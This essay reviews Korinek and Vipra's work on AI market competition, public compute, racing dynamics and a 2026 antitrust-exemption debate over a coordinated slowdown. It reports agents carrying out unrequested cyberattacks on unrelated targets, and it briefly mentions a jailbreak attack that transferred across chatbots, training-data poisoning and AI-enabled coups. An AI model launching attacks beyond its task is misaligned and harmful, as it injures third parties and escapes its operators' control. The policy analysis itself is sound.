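Korinek and Vipra's revised working paper of October 2024 has a shorter and milder list of remedies.

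| Remedy | 2023 paper | October 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger merger powers | Yes | Yes |
| Scrutiny of partnerships and early access | Yes | Yes |
| Non-discrimination rules | Yes | Yes |
| Regular collection of cost data | Yes | No |
| Limits on non-compete clauses | Yes | No |
| Separation of cloud providers from model developers | Possible | No |
| Licences and price caps | Possible | No |
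| Break-ups | Last resort | No |
| Easier switching between models | Briefly | In more detail |
| Mandatory data sharing | No | In some cases |

Dropping break-ups and price caps makes sense for a market the revision describes as fiercely competitive. The case for dropping the milder measures is less clear. Cost data, for example, would help regulators judge whether that competition can last.

Data sharing is meant to weaken the feedback loop between a chatbot's popularity and its quality. Korinek and Vipra suggest creating public datasets, giving all developers access to training data and, in some cases, making sharing mandatory. They acknowledge that this conflicts with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts transfers of personal data between firms. The benefits of sharing may also be small because, by their account, user data is not the main source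 of better models.

The proposals on switching seem more promising. Korinek and Vipra suggest services that offer several chatbots for a single monthly fee, so that trying a second one costs nothing extra. They also suggest common technical standards, so that a business can change models without rewriting its software. Judging by OpenRouter, the market can provide some of this without regulation.

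For models that become platforms, the revision draws on the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for large "gatekeeper" companies. A company normally has to meet the Act's size thresholds for three years before it counts as a gatekeeper, which is a long time in a market where the lead changes every few months.

### What competition authorities have done

Authorities have so far relied mainly on the conventional tools. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) moved to block Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, and the companies abandoned the deal in 2022. Vipra and Myers West report that the FTC feared Nvidia would restrict its rivals' access to Arm's technology. In January 2024 the FTC began an inquiry into the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. That July, the FTC, the US Department of Justice and the British and EU authorities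 jointly stated their concerns about such partnerships and about control over chips, data and other inputs.

In 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated Microsoft's business software. Hale (2026) reported in October, in *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog over alleged dominance*, that Microsoft could receive "strategic market status", which would let the authority set rules for its conduct. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reported that the authority thinks Microsoft makes switching too difficult for customers. Claessens (2026), in *Office, Defender, Copilot… Microsoft dans le viseur du Royaume-Uni pour ses logiciels*, reported that after five months of investigation the authority was considering measures that could affect Copilot, the security product Defender and Microsoft's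 commercial offers.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* that the authority is also examining whether Microsoft misled customers when it added Copilot to its 365 subscriptions and raised their price. Customers could have chosen a cheaper "Classic" plan. This is a consumer protection question, but it bears on Vipra and Korinek's question of whether an AI assistant is a feature or a separate product. If Microsoft can sell the software without Copilot at a lower price, Copilot looks more like a separate product.

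Of the remedies in the 2023 paper, authorities have tried merger review and scrutiny of partnerships, and the UK may soon act on bundling. None of these cases involves a price cap, a licence or a break-up. The OECD recommends close monitoring, scrutiny of acquisitions and partnerships, and systems that work together. It warns that acting early may hamper innovation, while acting late may let concentration become entrenched.

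### Public compute

The OECD also wants governments to make compute easier to obtain. Public compute is one way to do this, but the 2023 paper does not recommend it. The only public compute program mentioned in the October 2024 revision is the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), as a way to support university researchers. Korinek and Vipra worried that universities were losing talent. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

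Vipra and Myers West do not recommend public compute either, and they criticize the plans for NAIRR. The plans called for at least 18 providers, but with compute so scarce, NAIRR would probably still have needed a contract with one of the large cloud companies. Vipra and Myers West also warn that dominant firms can easily capture subsidies. After the US passed subsidies for chip manufacturing in 2022, TSMC, which already dominated the production of advanced chips, was one of the companies that announced a large investment.

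Vipra made a fuller case for public compute with Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts and divides public compute into four categories.

| Type | Example | Most useful for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose public computers | US Department of Energy supercomputers | Scientific research, smaller firms | Spreading money too thinly |
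| Public computers built for AI | UK AI Research Resource | AI research, the domestic AI industry | Entrenching monopolies |
| Networks of smaller data centres | India's Open Cloud Compute | The domestic compute industry | Untested on a large scale |
| Vouchers and subsidies for private cloud services | IndiaAI mission | AI start-ups, scientific research | Subsidising incumbents |

Governments that build their own computers have to choose the right hardware years in advance. The UK built its ARCHER2 supercomputer entirely from conventional processors, which are poorly suited to AI research. Vouchers let users choose hardware that suits their work, but much of the money is likely to go to the cloud companies that already lead the market. Governments that build their own computers will probably also spend heavily with a dominant company, because they will buy many of the chips from Nvidia,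 but they will own the machines and can decide who uses them.

Davies and Vipra suggest several ways to keep the benefits public. Programs could require users to publish their findings and share the models they train. Independent boards could allocate computing time, and public facilities could test hardware from smaller suppliers. Davies and Vipra say that public compute cannot overcome market concentration on its own, and they recommend antitrust measures alongside it, such as fair access to CUDA. Public compute is therefore better seen as an addition to Vipra and Korinek's remedies than a replacement for them.

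The programmes are also very small by the industry's standards. At the time of *Computing Commons*, the NAIRR pilot had $30 million from the federal government and $80 million in private contributions. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every day in the third quarter of 2026. The UK paused a planned supercomputer that would have cost about £900 million over five to six years. The five largest US technology firms spent roughly that much on capital projects every day in 2025.

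Programmes of this size cannot pay for a frontier model, but they can help many researchers and start-ups. The people Davies and Vipra interviewed said that most of these need only a small cluster of chips. The start-ups would mostly compete behind the frontier, where competition is already strong. The argument for public compute on its current scale therefore rests less on increasing competition than on supporting research that companies have little reason to fund, including independent assessment of their models.

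## Is AI safer with few developers or many?

When there are few developers, each is under less pressure to cut corners on safety, and governments can watch them more easily. But each developer has more money, more political influence and more customers who depend on it. Vipra and Korinek describe risks from having few developers and from having many. They want governments to keep the market open and hold the leading developers to strict safety standards, though in their revised paper they doubt that governments can always do both. The conflict between these goals became a practical problem in autumn 2026, when AI companies sought permission to slow down together.

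### Why competition could make AI less safe

Vipra and Korinek fear that competing developers will neglect safety research and release dangerous capabilities before society is ready for them. If so, a responsible monopolist would be safer than many competing developers. They add that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. In early 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic both published statements about putting safety first, but Vipra and Korinek doubt that the companies would keep to these intentions given the need for profit and the influence of investors such as Microsoft and Google.

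Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* is about this kind of race. A small invented example, separate from their model, shows the mechanism. Several equally able developers are racing to build a very powerful model. Each chooses a risk r, the probability that its model causes a catastrophe if it finishes first. Skipping safety work saves time, so a developer's chance of winning is its own r divided by the sum of everyone's. It values a safe win at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's safe win at v, which lies between 0 and 1. If each of n developers makes the best choice given what the others do, they all settle on:

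r = (1 − v)(n − 1) / [n + (1 − v)(n − 1)]

If two developers care only about winning (v = 0), each accepts a risk r of 1/3. Both would do better at 5%, since each would still win half the time and catastrophe would be far less likely. But neither can trust the other to stay at 5%, because if one stayed there, the other could raise its risk to 20% and win four times out of five.

| Number of developers | Risk if v = 0 | Risk if v = 0.5 | Risk if v = 0.9 |
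|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 44% | 29% | 7% |
| 10 | 47% | 31% | 8% |

In this example, most of the danger appears when a developer gains its first rival. Going from ten developers to five barely reduces it, but it falls a great deal if developers care less about losing. The percentages depend on the example's invented rule for who wins, and real developers sell a series of models rather than competing in a single race. Still, the example suggests that merging a few frontier developers would do little for safety unless it ended the race.

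Competition can also reward safety if customers prefer safer products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concluded that developers now also need to slow down. One reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, against targets unrelated to their task. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents show that competition has not been enough to keep models safe, though it may not have caused the failures.

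Monitoring gets harder as the number of developers grows, even if each developer is fairly careful. If each has a 2% chance per year of a serious breach that inspectors miss, the chance of at least one such breach in a year is about 4% with two developers and 18% with ten.

### Why concentration could make it less safe

A monopolist could use its profits to build more powerful models sooner. Vipra and Korinek add that dominant firms may be able to press chip suppliers and skilled workers for better terms. If five developers each have $10 billion to spend on a model, none can build a $50 billion one, but a single firm with the same total budget can. More powerful models can malfunction in more ways, and people can misuse them for more purposes.

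However, a firm without rivals has less reason to spend the money. Developers' compute budgets have grown very quickly while competition has been intense, which suggests that rivalry has been the stronger force so far. A monopolist may also restrict supply to keep prices high. Vipra and Korinek point out that this could be a benefit where using AI harms other people.

Concentration also means more people rely on the same model. Vipra and Korinek give the example of a model that misjudges demand for consumer goods because of gender stereotypes, causing firms throughout the economy to make too much of some products and too little of others. An attacker could tamper with the training data, and the damage could carry over into every fine-tuned version. The developer could also withdraw access, which might ruin businesses built on the model.

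Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each model fails on one day in 1,000. Each hospital loses its system about once every three years. But if they all share one model, all 100 lose it on the same day. If they use ten models that fail independently, a typical failure affects ten hospitals and the other 90 can help.

Real models may not fail independently. Vipra and Korinek cite an attack that Zou and colleagues developed using the published weights of Meta's Llama. The attack also got around the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, so having several suppliers was little protection. Vipra and Korinek ask whether some critical systems should use foundation models at all.

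Large developers may also weaken the rules meant to restrain them, a problem economists call regulatory capture. According to Vipra and Korinek, Google and Microsoft pressed the EU to regulate companies that build on general models rather than those that make them. A dominant developer gains more from this kind of lobbying and has more money to spend on it.

Companies can also capture regulation by supporting strict rules. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process that makers of generic drugs can't afford. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Motives are hard to establish, because a developer that feared its own technology and one that feared competitors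 could support the same rule. It is easier to establish whom a rule affects. For example, a rule that applies only to the most capable models spares most small developers.

### Can a market be both open and strictly regulated?

Vipra and Korinek thought in 2023 that governments should pursue both competition and safety. They wrote in the revised paper that if AI comes to pose serious safety risks, the goal of a competitive market "will have to be sacrificed". They gave the example of open release, which is highly desirable economically but which they thought would no longer be feasible in that case.

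The race example supports the 2023 position if regulators can enforce the rules. If a regulator could hold every developer to a risk of at most 5%, the risk would be no higher with ten developers than with two. The number of developers would then matter mainly because regulators would have to inspect them all.

Open release is harder to reconcile with safety. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a closed model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Other competition measures pose much less of a problem. Blocking a cloud company's purchase of a start-up, for example, does not give anyone access to a dangerous model. The revision's warning therefore seems too broad, since competition and safety conflict mainly where competition depends on giving more people unrestricted access.

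In a model by Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, stricter safety expectations for incumbents can make it easier for newcomers to enter the market. Suppose, for example, that a well-known developer spends $100 million on a model, including $30 million on safety work because a scandal would badly damage its reputation. A newcomer under less scrutiny could match the model's performance for $70 million, but its model would be less safe. If regulators held both to the same standard, the newcomer would have to spend $100 million too.

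### Who should have dangerous capabilities?

Many people besides the frontier developers may eventually have the capabilities of today's best models. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe how falling costs give more actors access to a given capability and also let the largest spenders advance further. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell threefold each year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years, which far more companies and governments could afford. A leading developer that still spent $1 billion could then build a model that would cost $27 billion today.

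The leaders are therefore likely to reach a dangerous capability first, and defenders have some time before it spreads. In cybersecurity, defenders may have about six or seven months, based on Barry's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) for restricting proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to many actors. The case is most persuasive when a single user could do enormous harm. If 1,000 groups could each make a dangerous virus, and each had a 0.1% chance of releasing one in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With five groups it would be 0.5%. One reply is that restrictions only delay the spread, because costs keep falling. Another is that the few who keep the capability gain power over everyone else.

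*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about the risk that someone uses AI to seize a country. Today that requires the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but someone with sole control of very capable AI might need far fewer people. Rival developers could make a coup harder, because its opponents would have comparable systems. Korinek and Vipra also see measures against excessive concentration as a check on the accumulation of power.

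This is a reason to have several frontier developers, but having several does not require giving everyone the weights. Five well-guarded developers might be enough to prevent any one of them from dominating, and they would add little to the danger in the virus example, but they would be a weak check if all five answered to the same government.

Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience ahead of nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Resilience means limiting the damage an attack can do, whoever carries it out. A company that fixes a flaw in its software is safer from attackers with closed models, downloaded models or no model, and the fix still works after restrictions on access have failed. However, some defences are slow to build. A company may fix a flaw within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. Restricting access could give defenders that time, but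 it would achieve little if they did not use it.

### The 2026 request for an antitrust exemption

An agreement between developers could end a race that none of them wants, but it could also hide collusion. Vipra and Korinek gave the example of companies that evaluate one another's models and agree to be lenient. Companies that had agreed to reduce environmental damage had sometimes run into trouble with competition law. Vipra and Korinek suggested that competition authorities specify which safety agreements are lawful, possibly including shared voluntary objectives and non-binding commitments.

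Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in 2026. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. Amodei proposed a wider plan in September, arguing that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. Under the plan, independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

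*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. They differed on what they wanted from government. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without breaking the law. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that Altman promised to admit evaluators too, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption to address safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Law360) reported that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

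Letting developers talk to each other is a much smaller concession than letting them agree to slow down. Suppose four developers each spend $10 billion a year on training and agree to halve it. Together they save $20 billion a year and none falls behind the others, but their customers wait longer for better models. A cartel might want the same agreement for purely commercial reasons. On 21 September, AP reported that a new lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paid subscribers (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

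US officials were mostly sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging". Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a small group of companies with shared commercial interests write the rules behind a waiver.

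A slowdown by the leaders would not by itself protect them from competition. Open-weight models are only months behind, so the leaders could lose their advantage during a long pause if their followers kept going. The accusation that a slowdown would entrench the leaders is more plausible if the agreed limits also applied to the followers, or if the shared standards were expensive for newcomers to meet.

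The EU has no equivalent waiver. Constantin explains that it abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. By 12 September, nobody had asked the EU for clearance. A US exemption would not protect the companies under EU law if their slowdown affected European customers. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports a view opposed to the race argument and says that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

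Antitrust specialists have suggested a middle course, close to what Vipra and Korinek recommended in 2023. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most experts rejected a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance. This could include business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a planned agreement. One expert cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had defended a ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect public safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

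The companies have apparently not obtained an exemption. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. If a law set the limits, the companies would not have to agree on them among themselves, which would remove much of the antitrust problem. Meanwhile, the promises about evaluators are voluntary. Elham Tabassi of Brookings told Huamani and Chan that such auditing remains under the companies' control until they make firm, public commitments.

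### Withholding a model

A developer can withhold a dangerous model, or offer it only to customers it trusts, without an exemption. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of believing that frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute".

Restricting access to a model that finds security flaws can be sensible, because attackers could use it too, and giving it to defenders first allows time for repairs. But the developer also decides which defenders benefit. If it chooses one of two competing security firms, that firm can start finding its customers' flaws at once, while its rival may wait six or seven months for a comparable open-weight model and lose customers in the meantime. OpenAI's early release of GPT-4 to selected companies raised a similar concern. With a model that finds security flaws, however, a regulator cannot simply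 order equal access for everyone, because attackers would get it too. It could instead require the developer to publish its criteria, treat competing firms alike and lift the restriction once similar models are freely available.

The developer itself may gain even more than its chosen customers. A company that withholds a model from the public for safety reasons can still use it for its own research, which could extend its lead. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' best tools, as far as safety allows, so that no company gets too far ahead in research.
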